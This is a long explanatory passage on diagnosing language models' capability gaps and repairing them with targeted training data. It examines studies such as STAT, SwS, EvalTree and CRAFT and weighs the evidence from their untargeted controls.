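Too few training examples of a skill is the simplest diagnosis and the hardest to confirm, because it is difficult to count how often a skill appears in billions of pages of text. Researchers can instead add examples and see what changes, as Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did for English grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*.

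BLiMP tests models on 67 grammatical constructions, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. In one construction, the word "ever" needs a word such as "only" in the right place. "Only a teacher who the students like would ever say that" is grammatical, but "A teacher who only the students like would ever say that" is not.

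Renduchintala and Bhatia pretrained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, on 100 million tokens of web text. It scored below 50% on nine constructions. For each of these, they trained another model from scratch, replacing 1% of the web text with documents written by a larger model. The documents imitated many kinds of ordinary writing, and each was meant to include a sentence with the weak construction, for a total of about 3,000 such sentences per model. A control model was trained with the same share of random synthetic text. Renduchintala and Bhatia also tried smaller amounts of the targeted text.

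These are the scores for five of the nine constructions, in percent:

| Construction | Web text only | Untargeted control | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" in the right place for "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with words such as "every" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticised" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
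| Questions involving two joined clauses | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Matching "themselves" to the right noun | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

At the full dose, eight of the nine constructions improved, although two of them remained below 50%. The average score across all of BLiMP generally held steady or rose slightly. For most constructions, adding more targeted text gave better results, but the first two rows show that a small dose can have erratic effects.

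The most surprising result is the rise from 37.2% to 72.3% at the smallest dose, which contained only about 30 examples of the construction. The model trained on each example 20 times, but training on far more ordinary text still did not match this score. A model of the same design trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, a hundred times as much, scored 36.2%. Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

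This may be less impressive than it looks, though. The model has to choose between "It's herself who Karen criticised" and an ungrammatical sentence like "It's herself who criticised Karen". To choose correctly, it only has to learn that a noun follows "It's herself who", and the added sentences all followed that template. No pattern this simple works for "The sisters who met Alice taught themselves", where the model has to skip the nearest noun to match "themselves" with "sisters". That could be why the model did not improve on this construction.

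The control with random text is also less decisive than it seems. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested every model on all 67 constructions, and text aimed at two other constructions raised the "only" score to about 45%, half the gain from text aimed at "only" itself. Still, each of the eight constructions that improved scored highest with the mixture aimed at it, which is good evidence that a shortage of examples contributed to the failures.

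The result may not carry over to much larger models, since Renduchintala and Bhatia tried only one small design. They also added the text during pretraining, whereas developers usually have to repair a released model after pretraining. A dose above 1% might have fixed the failure on "themselves", so that failure does not establish a limit of the design.

### Reading the cause from a trial repair

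To investigate a suspected gap, a developer can fine-tune the existing model on a small number of examples and see how its performance changes. Pretraining a large model again for every suspected gap would be far too expensive. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced this method as a way to interpret results on challenge datasets, which are collections of questions designed to make models fail.

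They fine-tuned a model on part of a challenge dataset, then tested it on the rest and on the original test. They interpreted the results as follows:

- If the model now does well on both tests, its original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model itself.
- If the score on the original test falls, the challenge examples conflict with the original data in some way, perhaps because they contain a shortcut.

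Several of the datasets tested whether a model could tell if one sentence followed from another. One added the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence. After training on just 100 of these examples, one model closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered questions, without much harm to the original score. But training on spelling mistakes helped very little, even in a version of the model that could read individual characters.

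The most useful warning came from the numerical reasoning dataset, where one model closed the entire gap after 100 examples, but probably by learning simple rules rather than how to reason about quantities. Its score on the original test dropped substantially, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could get more than 80% of the numerical questions right. For example, 35% of the questions had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it.

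Something similar happened with a reading test in which each passage ended with a misleading sentence. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered the score on the original test by 7%. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found the same trade-off with questions about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved performance on altered questions but reduced it on the original tests.

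These models were small and trained for a single task, so the three interpretations need care when applied to a modern language model. If a model does well on new three-digit products after training on 100 others, it may have had the ability all along or learned only a pattern specific to three-digit numbers. If the model doesn't improve, 100 examples may have been too few, and models can fail to learn multiplication without written steps even with much more training. Liu and colleagues varied the number of examples because one small trial could give the wrong impression.

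### Examples that training fails to teach

A trial repair can also fail because the model has not learned the examples it was given. To check this, a developer can test the model on those examples. If it gets them right but fails on new ones, it has learned something too narrow. If it gets both wrong, more examples of the same kind may not help either.

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (ACL 2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues measured how often models fail to learn examples they were trained on. They fine-tuned models on ten datasets until training converged, then turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions and asked each one five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model never chose the right option. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

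The true share may well be higher. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five attempts right about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and the example would then not be counted. Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it.

Xue and colleagues identified five causes. They looked for signs of each one and tried a remedy to see whether the explanation was plausible. The gains below are in percentage points, over several Qwen and Llama 2 models.

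| Why the model did not learn the example | Sign | Remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacked knowledge that the example builds on | Before fine-tuning, it repeatedly failed questions about the underlying facts | Pretrain further on documents about those facts, then fine-tune again | 9.4 to 14.1 |
| The example contradicted what it had learned in pretraining | Before fine-tuning, it gave a wrong answer with high confidence | Pretrain further on reliable sources about the disputed facts | 1.6 to 2.8 |
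| Training examples contradicted one another | Very similar questions had different answers | Remove wrong answers, and keep valid but conflicting examples in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later examples displaced earlier ones | Accuracy on a dataset depended on whether it came early or late in training | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from datasets where accuracy drops | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| It had too little training on rare or complex patterns | A fixed number of passes ended while the model was still improving | Continue until performance on separate validation data stops improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

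Fixing missing knowledge produced gains several times larger than fixing the other causes. Longer fine-tuning made little difference in these cases because the model first needed the facts that the examples relied on. Corrective data for long multiplication could have the same problem if the model does not reliably get single-digit products right, and those would need to be taught first. Contradictory examples are easier to deal with in arithmetic than in law or medicine because a program can find every wrong product before training.

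The gains come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which causes matter most. They are also changes in overall accuracy, which could rise even if the model still gets the same examples wrong. To check whether a remedy worked, a developer should therefore retest the model on the examples it had missed and on new questions that require the same skill.

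## Turning failures into new training problems

If a model needs more arithmetic examples, a program can write them, and it can write only problems with many carries if those are the ones the model gets wrong. Most subjects have no such generator, so the developer has to work out what the failed questions have in common, find or write new questions that require the same skill, make sure the answers are right, and keep the questions at a level the model can learn from.

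*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) suggests that generating more data of every kind, without first diagnosing a model's failures, may not close capability gaps. As models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on more and more synthetic data, skills that were already fairly strong tended to get stronger, while weak ones often improved little or got worse.

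### Weighing the benefit against the harm

*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) examines which weak spots are worth repairing with data. The researchers trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify text. One task was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and another was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were more than 93% accurate overall but did much worse on certain groups of sentences.

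To find these groups, the researchers clustered sentences that the model represents in a similar way internally, then picked the clusters with the most errors. They ran a small trial on each cluster, training the model again on its original data plus part of the cluster, and measured two things:

benefit = accuracy on the rest of the cluster after the trial − accuracy before it

harm = accuracy on all validation questions before the trial − accuracy after it

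This resembles the trial repairs of Liu, Schwartz and Smith, except that the outcome now determines where to focus effort. A good candidate produces a clear benefit and almost no harm.

Measuring the benefit without the harm can be misleading, because a model can do better on a cluster of positive sentences just by answering "positive" more often. In the film review task, clusters in which every sentence had the same correct label had an average benefit of 13.2 percentage points but an average harm of 19.3. Clusters with mixed labels had an average benefit of only 1.1 points but no measurable harm, and the researchers used those.

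The trials also ruled out one dataset. Its task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and its labels were inconsistent. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. Every way of clustering this dataset led to high harm, and pilot attempts at adding examples brought no tangible benefit, so the dataset needed cleaning first.

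For the clusters that passed, GPT-3 wrote similar sentences and twelve people labelled them, each working on one cluster for 90 minutes. The sentences the model misjudged went into the training set. Accuracy rose from 81.45% to 83.00% on the two weak film review clusters and from 60.57% to 64.85% on ten weak clusters in the other task. Overall accuracy also rose, by 0.55 points on film reviews and 0.16 points on the other task. The ten clusters averaged only 88 test questions each, so the gain there is about four more correct answers per cluster.

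He, Ribeiro and Khani also tried an untargeted control in the film review task, in which GPT-3 wrote the same number of examples but started from random sentences. Accuracy on the weak clusters fell to 78.91%, and overall accuracy fell from 93.77% to 93.17%. Targeting the weak clusters therefore helped, at least for one small model on one simple task.

### Naming the missing skill

A cluster shows that a model fails certain questions together, but someone still has to work out why. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) used a teacher model to do this in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*. Their method, STAT, is for a student model that barely improves when it trains again on the same problems.

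The problems came from MATH, a collection of high school competition problems with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the test problems for diagnosis and measured results on the other 4,000. They took a list of 128 skills, such as "modular arithmetic" and "solving equations", from earlier work, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every problem with up to five skills that it requires. The method then has three steps:

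1. **Find the hard questions.** The student solves the diagnostic questions step by step. A reward model, which estimates how good each step is, gives every step a score from 0 to 1. A question counts as hard if the last step or the average scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This requires no answer key.
2. **Name the missing skills.** GPT-4o-mini reads about 500 hard questions with the student's answers. For each one, it picks two or three skills from the list that the student failed to apply.
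3. **Build the training set.** One version, STAT-Sel, reuses old problems. For every missing skill on every hard question, it draws five training problems that need that skill, so a skill missing from 100 hard questions comes up ten times as often as one missing from ten. The other version, STAT-Syn, has the teacher read three such problems, write two new ones and solve each of them three times. A new problem stays only if at least two of its solutions agree.

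Both versions produce 9,500 pairs of questions and answers.

The first step is fairly imprecise. In a test with a small Qwen model, the reward model flagged 92% of the wrong answers, but about 30% of the answers it flagged were correct. Some of those may still have deserved attention, because a student model can reach the right answer through a faulty step.

#### An ellipse problem that was not about ellipses

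One of the hard questions shows why the teacher looks for skills and not topics. A circle passes through the two foci of the ellipse kx² + y² = 1, where k is greater than 1, and touches the ellipse at two points on the x-axis. (The foci are the points inside an ellipse that define its shape.) The task is to find k.

The ellipse crosses the x-axis at a distance of 1/√k from the centre, and each focus is √(1 − 1/k) from the centre. The circle has the same centre, so both distances are equal to its radius:

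√(1 − 1/k) = 1/√k

Squaring both sides gives 1 − 1/k = 1/k, so k = 2.

The student reached an equivalent equation but incorrectly simplified it to one that is true for every k, and concluded that the problem has no single answer.

Matching new examples to this question by topic would add more ellipse problems. One comparison method did this, using numerical representations of the text to find similar questions. It produced a problem about the distance between the foci of another ellipse, which would not have given the student practice at the step where it failed. STAT's teacher model identified "solving equations" as the missing skill and wrote a short equation to solve, with no geometry.

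Equation solving and basic arithmetic were among the skills most often missing in all three student models that He, Panigrahi and colleagues tested, even though the questions covered subjects as advanced as precalculus. So a student model that fails a hard geometry problem may need practice with much simpler algebra.

The diagnosis of the ellipse problem missed an early step where the student swapped the ellipse's width and height, which the published example marks as correct. The mistake happened not to affect the final equation. A different teacher would also have produced a rather different training set, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified only 43% of the missing skills that GPT-4o-mini did.

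#### Results on MATH

The table shows percent accuracy on the 4,000 test problems. Ordinary fine-tuning used the 7,500 original training problems, and every other training set had 9,500 pairs.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.0 | 55.8 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.8 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| Old problems similar to the hard questions | 46.0 | 57.5 | 27.4 |
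| New problems similar to the hard questions | 48.8 | 56.4 | 28.4 |
| Old problems for missing skills (STAT-Sel) | 51.5 | 58.4 | 32.4 |
| New problems for missing skills (STAT-Syn) | 50.2 | 59.4 | 34.5 |

Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.8 points from ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5 from STAT-Sel. This comparison slightly favors STAT because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it used 1,000 problems from the test collection to choose its data. The similarity methods had the same information, so they are a fairer comparison. STAT-Sel beat training on reused similar problems by 5.5 points on this model. STAT-Syn beat training on newly written similar problems by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance on a test of this size.

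The researchers also trained the models further with reinforcement learning on the MATH problems. Llama-3.2-3B still benefited from STAT, scoring 52.2% with STAT-Sel first and 45.4% with reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-3B mostly lost that benefit on MATH, scoring 62.8% with STAT-Sel first, 61.8% with STAT-Syn first and 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone, though its average over all nine tests was still about two points higher with STAT. For Qwen, reinforcement learning could apparently produce most of the same improvement on MATH without a diagnosis.

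#### Results on other tests

Some of the improvement carried over to problems outside MATH. On GSM8K, a test of grade school word problems, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 73.0% to 80.2% with STAT-Sel, 79.2% with STAT-Syn, and 75.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-3B had less room to improve and gained 1.4 points with STAT-Sel and 0.4 with STAT-Syn.

MATH-perturb is more revealing because it consists of altered MATH problems. In its simple version, the original solution method still works, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 33.7% to 39.8% with STAT-Sel and 39.1% with STAT-Syn. In the hard version, the original method fails, and the score rose only from 12.2% to 13.3% with STAT-Sel and 14.7% with STAT-Syn, or three and seven more correct answers out of 279. Training on reused problems that were merely similar to the hard questions also gave 14.7%. Qwen2.5-3B stayed at 24.0% with STAT-Sel and reached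 25.1% with STAT-Syn.

The students therefore improved much more on problems where a familiar method still applied than on problems where they had to notice that it didn't. The researchers then used some questions from the hard version to make a new list of missing skills, and trained again on MATH problems that need those skills. This produced a larger gain of 3 to 4 points on the hard version.

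The most striking gains were on AIME, a math competition for strong high school students, but they deserve the least weight because each year's AIME has only 30 questions and the researchers scored it by pass@64, which counts a question as solved if any of 64 attempts is correct. On the 2025 questions, Llama-3.2-3B went from 16.7% to 30.0% with STAT-Syn, or from five questions to nine.

All three students were also small, with one to three billion weights, and larger models may not have the same basic gaps in algebra. The researchers report results from a single random seed.

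#### A repair that also changed its test

In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) adapted STAT to medical facts about diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on questions about single facts, found the facts it still got wrong, and trained it on new questions about those. A judge model separated the facts Qwen3-14B had missed from faulty items, which the researchers removed.

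The student reached 100% on the validation questions that remained. This is weak evidence of how well the repair generalised, because those questions had guided the repair and the set no longer included some of the questions the student had failed. Better evidence comes from questions that require a chain of three to five facts, where reinforcement learning produced larger and steadier gains when it started from a repaired model.

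### Writing problems for reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can use a problem that the student always gets wrong, because the training example supplies the answer. Reinforcement learning depends on the student sometimes finding the answer itself, so it can't use such a problem. The formula behind GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, shows why.

GRPO has the student answer each problem several times and gives each answer a score, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

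Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With eight answers to a problem, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
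| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | None to discourage |

If all eight answers are wrong, every score is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the top of the fraction zero for each answer. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The student learns nothing from the problem, and the same happens when all eight answers are correct.

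Problems the student rarely solves are almost as bad. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer only 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). So the questions that reveal a gap most clearly are the worst ones to train on this way.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) calls this the "zero advantage trap". To escape it, the paper has a teacher break a problem into a tree of smaller ones, write harder variants of the smallest, and combine them into new full problems. It keeps only the new problems that the student sometimes solves.

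*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach the year before. It uses failures to choose topics for new, more manageable problems, then trains the student on those problems.

#### Deciding what counts as a failure

SwS begins with a short round of reinforcement learning on existing problems, recording the student's accuracy on each problem at every pass through the data. A problem counts as a weakness if the student's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and trends downwards.

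Suppose the student makes eight attempts at a problem on each of three passes. The problem counts as a weakness if the student gets three, then two, then one of them right, but not if it gets one, then two, then three right, because ordinary training is already helping. A strict reading of the formula leaves out even a problem that the student gets wrong on every attempt, because a flat line at zero is not a downward trend. Liang and colleagues clearly mean to include such problems.

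The researchers look for weaknesses after a first round of training because many early failures don't last. Before that round, the Qwen model failed many problems that it then quickly learned to solve, so new problems aimed at those failures would have been wasted. After the round, Qwen2.5-7B had 915 weaknesses among about 12,000 MATH problems.

#### Dividing the budget

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then lists the concepts in each failed problem, such as "distance and midpoint formulas in 3D space", and writes new problems that combine concepts from the same branch of mathematics. Each branch gets a share of the total in proportion to its failure rate:

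new problems for a branch = total × (branch's failure rate / sum of all failure rates)

If a model's failure rates are 20% in geometry, 15% in precalculus and 5% in algebra, a total of 40,000 problems can be divided in proportion to those rates. The rates add up to 40%, so geometry gets 40,000 × 20/40 = 20,000 problems, precalculus gets 15,000 and algebra gets 5,000.

The rule does not account for the size of each branch. If the 20% in geometry were 100 failures among 500 problems, and the 5% in algebra were 200 failures among 4,000, geometry would still get four times as many new problems. That suits a developer who wants an evenly capable model, but one who wants users to see as few errors as possible should also consider how often users ask each kind of question.

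A developer can also reallocate the budget after every round of training. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) did this for an AI agent, raising the share of training data for five kinds of task it was weak at over two rounds. The agent's success rate on held-out tasks of those kinds rose by 10 to 39 percentage points, though some of the gain may be due to selection bias.

#### Checking the answers

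Wrong reference answers are especially harmful in reinforcement learning because training then discourages correct answers. SwS uses other models to prevent this. It starts with a budget of a million new problems for each student, and two models rate their quality. In the experiment with the largest student, this check removed 78% of the problems it examined. A reasoning model then solves each remaining problem several times, and SwS keeps the problem only if at least half of the solutions reach the same answer.

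Finally, SwS filters the problems by difficulty. The student attempts each problem eight times, and SwS keeps those on which it matches the reference answer two to six times. About 35% of the problems were in this range. The student got most of the others either right every time or wrong every time.

Difficulty filtering also removes some faulty problems. In one new geometry problem, D was the midpoint of side BC, but BD was 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The problem still had a reference answer, 15/2. The student never gave that answer, so its measured accuracy on the problem was 0%, well below the cutoff.

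Liang and colleagues tested these checks on 500 MATH problems with known answers, using a fairly weak model to supply the reference answers:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Problems kept | Correct reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take a single answer | 500 | 80.6% |
| Take the most common answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| Also require more than half the answers to agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| Also require the student to match it at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

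About ten of the last 407 reference answers were still wrong. These errors are hard to catch because the student often makes the same mistake as the model that supplied the answer. Training will then reinforce that mistake.

To compare difficulty levels, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original problems plus 40,000 new ones that were either easy, medium or hard. The easy problems, which the model already solved five to seven times out of eight, gave the fastest improvement at first, but progress soon stopped. The hard ones, which it solved one to four times out of eight, led to slower but longer-lasting gains. A developer planning a long training run should therefore favour harder problems, or measure difficulty again as the model improves.

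#### Results and the missing comparison

Each student trained on the original problems plus 40,000 new ones. For comparison, the same model continued training on only the original problems for the same number of steps. The scores are average percentages over eight mathematics tests.

| Student | Original problems only | With SwS problems | Gain | Gain with repeated AIME attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
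| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The last column corrects for a weakness in the reported averages, which count only one attempt at each question even though two of the eight tests are AIME sets of 30 questions. On the 2025 set, the 32B model's score rose from 6.7% to 40.0% (from two questions to twelve) with one attempt, but from 24.6% to 31.8% when averaged over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt scores for both AIME sets reduces the 32B model's average gain to 4.3 points.

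The 7B model also improved on the larger tests, from 78.4% to 82.6% on 500 MATH problems and from 41.6% to 49.6% on 675 olympiad problems. It solved more of the training problems it had kept failing, too, with the largest improvement (20%) in intermediate algebra. It did so despite seeing each original problem only a quarter as often as the comparison model did.

These results show that new problems work better than repeating old ones more. How much the targeting contributed is unknown, because Liang and colleagues did not train a student on 40,000 synthetic problems written without regard to its weaknesses. Those problems would also have been new, and they could have gone through the same checks for answers and difficulty.

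The closest experiment to this control used existing problems. The researchers drew two sets of 40,000 problems from a large collection called Big-Math, one chosen to resemble the 7B model's failures and the other chosen at random. The model did better when trained on the first set. It also quickly mastered the random problems, which then provided no further training signal. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from the selected problems being harder, and filtering by difficulty could find harder problems without diagnosing the model's weaknesses.

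*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) includes a more direct test. Adding synthetic examples based on random training items lowered a model's score by 1.79 points, to 62.38. Basing the examples on a record of past failures instead raised the score to 68.24.

#### Working without a stronger teacher

STAT and the main version of SwS both depend on other models to write problems or check answers. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use. Liang and colleagues tested this case by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write, rate and answer its own problems. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 57.8%, but its 32-attempt scores fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2025.

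The model judged its own problems generously, and after the first round of training it got nearly half of them right on every attempt. A model that writes its own training problems can easily end up training on problems it can already solve.

### Looking for gaps before training

All of these methods wait for a model to fail. GoalCover, the system that Microsoft researchers describe in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, looks for missing capabilities in a training set before anyone trains on it. It has four phases:

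1. A developer states a goal, such as summarising laws accurately. A language model asks clarifying questions and divides the goal into narrow subgoals, such as keeping the amounts of money.
2. Another model scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (a direct demonstration), and explains each score.
3. For subgoals with a low average score, a model reads the explanations of the low scores and summarises what is missing.
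4. The system recommends what to add, and can generate examples for the missing capability.

To test whether the method detects gaps, the researchers created some by removing all the examples containing certain words from a dataset, then measured the scores again. When they removed health-related bills from a collection of American legislation, the average score for healthcare terminology fell from 0.232 to 0.022, while the score for general legislative summaries hardly changed.

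Across six such removals, they report that scores fell by an average of 25.6% for the targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the others. The six targeted falls in their results average about 32%, so the 25.6% figure seems too low. All these figures measure changes in the dataset's scores, not in a model's abilities. The test is also fairly easy, since removing every example that mentions hospitals and patients is bound to leave less healthcare terminology.

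The researchers then trained Qwen-3-14B with GRPO to summarise government reports for investors. GPT-5 graded the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Examples | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Reports that scored well on the subgoals | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic examples for the gaps | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Original reports and synthetic examples | 11,425 | 3.92 |
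| High-scoring reports and synthetic examples | 6,584 | 4.20 |

Removing more than half of the original reports improved the result, so relevance mattered more than quantity here. However, the researchers did not try a random selection of 4,375 reports, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the scoring.

The evidence that GoalCover filled particular gaps is weaker. Training on the high-scoring reports improved grades by about the same amount for nearly all of the ten kinds of report examined, which seems more like a general improvement in the data. Adding the synthetic examples to those reports raised the overall average, but the grade rose for one kind, stayed the same for three and fell for six.

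A developer could do a simpler version of this for arithmetic without a judge model. A program can count how many training problems have numbers of each length, or how many sums carry a digit through three columns in a row. If one kind of problem is missing, the developer can add examples of it before training. The developer can't tell from these counts whether the model needs the examples, because it may already have learned the skill in pretraining or be able to work it out from other problems.

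## Whether targeted data beats the same amount of untargeted data

Suppose a developer thinks a model struggles with carrying, and trains it on 1,000 sums with a lot of carrying. Its score on long sums rises from 40% to 70%. If 1,000 ordinary sums would have raised the score to 65%, only five of the 30 points came from aiming the data at carrying.

Few of the repairs described so far settle this question. STAT's closest comparisons were with sets of merely similar problems, and SwS was not compared with an untargeted set of new problems.

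### Other reasons for a higher score

Any extra practice on the same kind of material can help, because the model gets used to the form of the questions and answers. A teacher model's way of answering can also help, whatever the questions are about. *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report from Alibaba on a model for buying industrial supplies, describes fine-tuning the same model twice on identical questions, once with the original answers and once with the best of four answers from a teacher model. The teacher's answers raised the score on one programming test from 83.5% to 92.1% and on a test of graduate-level science from 71.2% to 78.3%, though the score on another programming test fell by 1.8 points. Targeting can't explain these changes, because the questions were the same both times.

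The teacher's answers also differed in length, and longer examples provide more training. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model averaged 55.0% on eight mathematics tests when the solutions were chosen at random and 58.7% when they were the 10,000 longest. The longest solutions contained 142 million tokens and the random ones 60 million, so datasets with the same number of examples can differ greatly in the amount of training they provide.

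An untargeted control deals with all of these explanations if the developer sets it up carefully. It should have the same source or generator, the same teacher, the same filters, about the same number of tokens and the same training settings. Only the choice of what to practise should differ. The gain then splits into two parts:

targeted − untrained = (untargeted − untrained) + (targeted − untargeted)

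The first bracket is the benefit of more training on this kind of material, and the second is the benefit of targeting the data. Calculating both requires the model's scores before the repair, after training on untargeted data, and after training on targeted data. Two training runs on equally good data can end with different scores, so each kind of data needs several runs.

The comparison is more informative when the control data is similar to the targeted data. Almost any set of addition problems will teach addition better than 1,000 random web pages, so beating the web pages is not evidence that the developer was right to target carrying.

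### EvalTree

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *EvalTree*. Their system uses a language model to describe the ability each benchmark question requires. It groups similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones until it reaches single questions. This produces a tree with broad abilities near the top and narrow ones further down. On the MATH benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about analysing geometry with trigonometry.

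The system calculates the model's accuracy at every node in the tree. A node counts as weak if its accuracy and that of every reasonably large node directly beneath it are all significantly below a threshold that the developer sets. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic operations, the search therefore moves down from "algebra" to "abstract algebra".

The significance test guards against misleading results from small samples. A model whose true accuracy is exactly at the 60% threshold would get four or fewer out of ten right about 17% of the time, so four out of ten is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold. The same model would get 16 or fewer out of 40 right less than 1% of the time. But a large tree involves many such tests, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for that, so some nodes will look weak by chance.

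They then had a language model write new training questions for Llama 3.1 8B, each aimed at a weakness drawn at random from the list. For the control, the same model wrote the same number of questions from a general description of what the benchmark tests. Over five random seeds, the targeted questions raised accuracy on MATH about 2.5 times as much as the general ones. The targeted questions also did slightly better than real questions from the part of the benchmark used to find the weaknesses.

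This is good evidence for targeting, but the conditions were favourable. The test questions came from the same benchmark used for the diagnosis, so any weakness the system found was sure to matter on the test.

### CRAFT

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, made the test harder by measuring the results on other benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their method also diagnoses failures in more detail than EvalTree does. A model can fail a word problem because it chose the wrong equation, miscalculated or left out the units, and EvalTree would record the same failure each time. CRAFT uses rubrics, lists of separate criteria for a good answer, and treats each criterion as a small test of one ability.

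The method works as follows:

1. A language model describes the ability behind each criterion. The finance collection has 629 questions with 10,806 criteria, and the legal one has 532 questions with 9,637.
2. The system arranges these descriptions in a tree with six levels.
3. The model under repair answers every question, and a judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed. A node's score is the share of its criteria that the model passed.
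4. The system searches for low-scoring nodes from the top down, considering only those with more than 30 criteria. It starts with a strict cutoff and relaxes it until it has enough weak nodes. Once it selects a node, it rules out everything directly above and below it, so that the weaknesses don't overlap.
5. A generator writes 40 prompts for each weak node, and a teacher answers them.

Gupta and colleagues compared the result with data from EvalTree's method and with an untargeted control, for which the generator started from randomly chosen questions in the same field. All three methods were limited to 1,000 examples and used the same teacher and training settings. They tested on six finance and seven legal benchmarks, none of which shared questions with the diagnosis. The benchmarks asked for short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list, while the diagnosis had used long ones.

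These are the average scores, in percent:

| Student | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Legal: random | Legal: EvalTree | Legal: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

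CRAFT beat random data in all eight comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in finance and 2 points in law. Most of that advantage came from two students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, which gained between 3.1 and 8.4 points, while the other two gained between 0.3 and 1.4. EvalTree's data beat random data in only five of the eight comparisons, and by an average of 0.7 points over all eight. Its large advantage on MATH did not carry over to these comparisons, where the tests differed from the diagnosis.

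How finely the developer divides the abilities seems to matter a great deal, and data targeted at a badly chosen category can apparently be worse than untargeted data. In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues took all the weak nodes from a single level of the tree. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 43.6% or 40.1% in law, depending on the level, compared with 46.9% with random data.

#### What weakens the result

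The paper doesn't report the students' scores before training, so readers can't tell whether CRAFT improved these models or only damaged them less than random data did. The second possibility is realistic, since ordinary fine-tuning made one of STAT's students worse at MATH, and training on long professional answers could easily make a model worse at multiple-choice questions.

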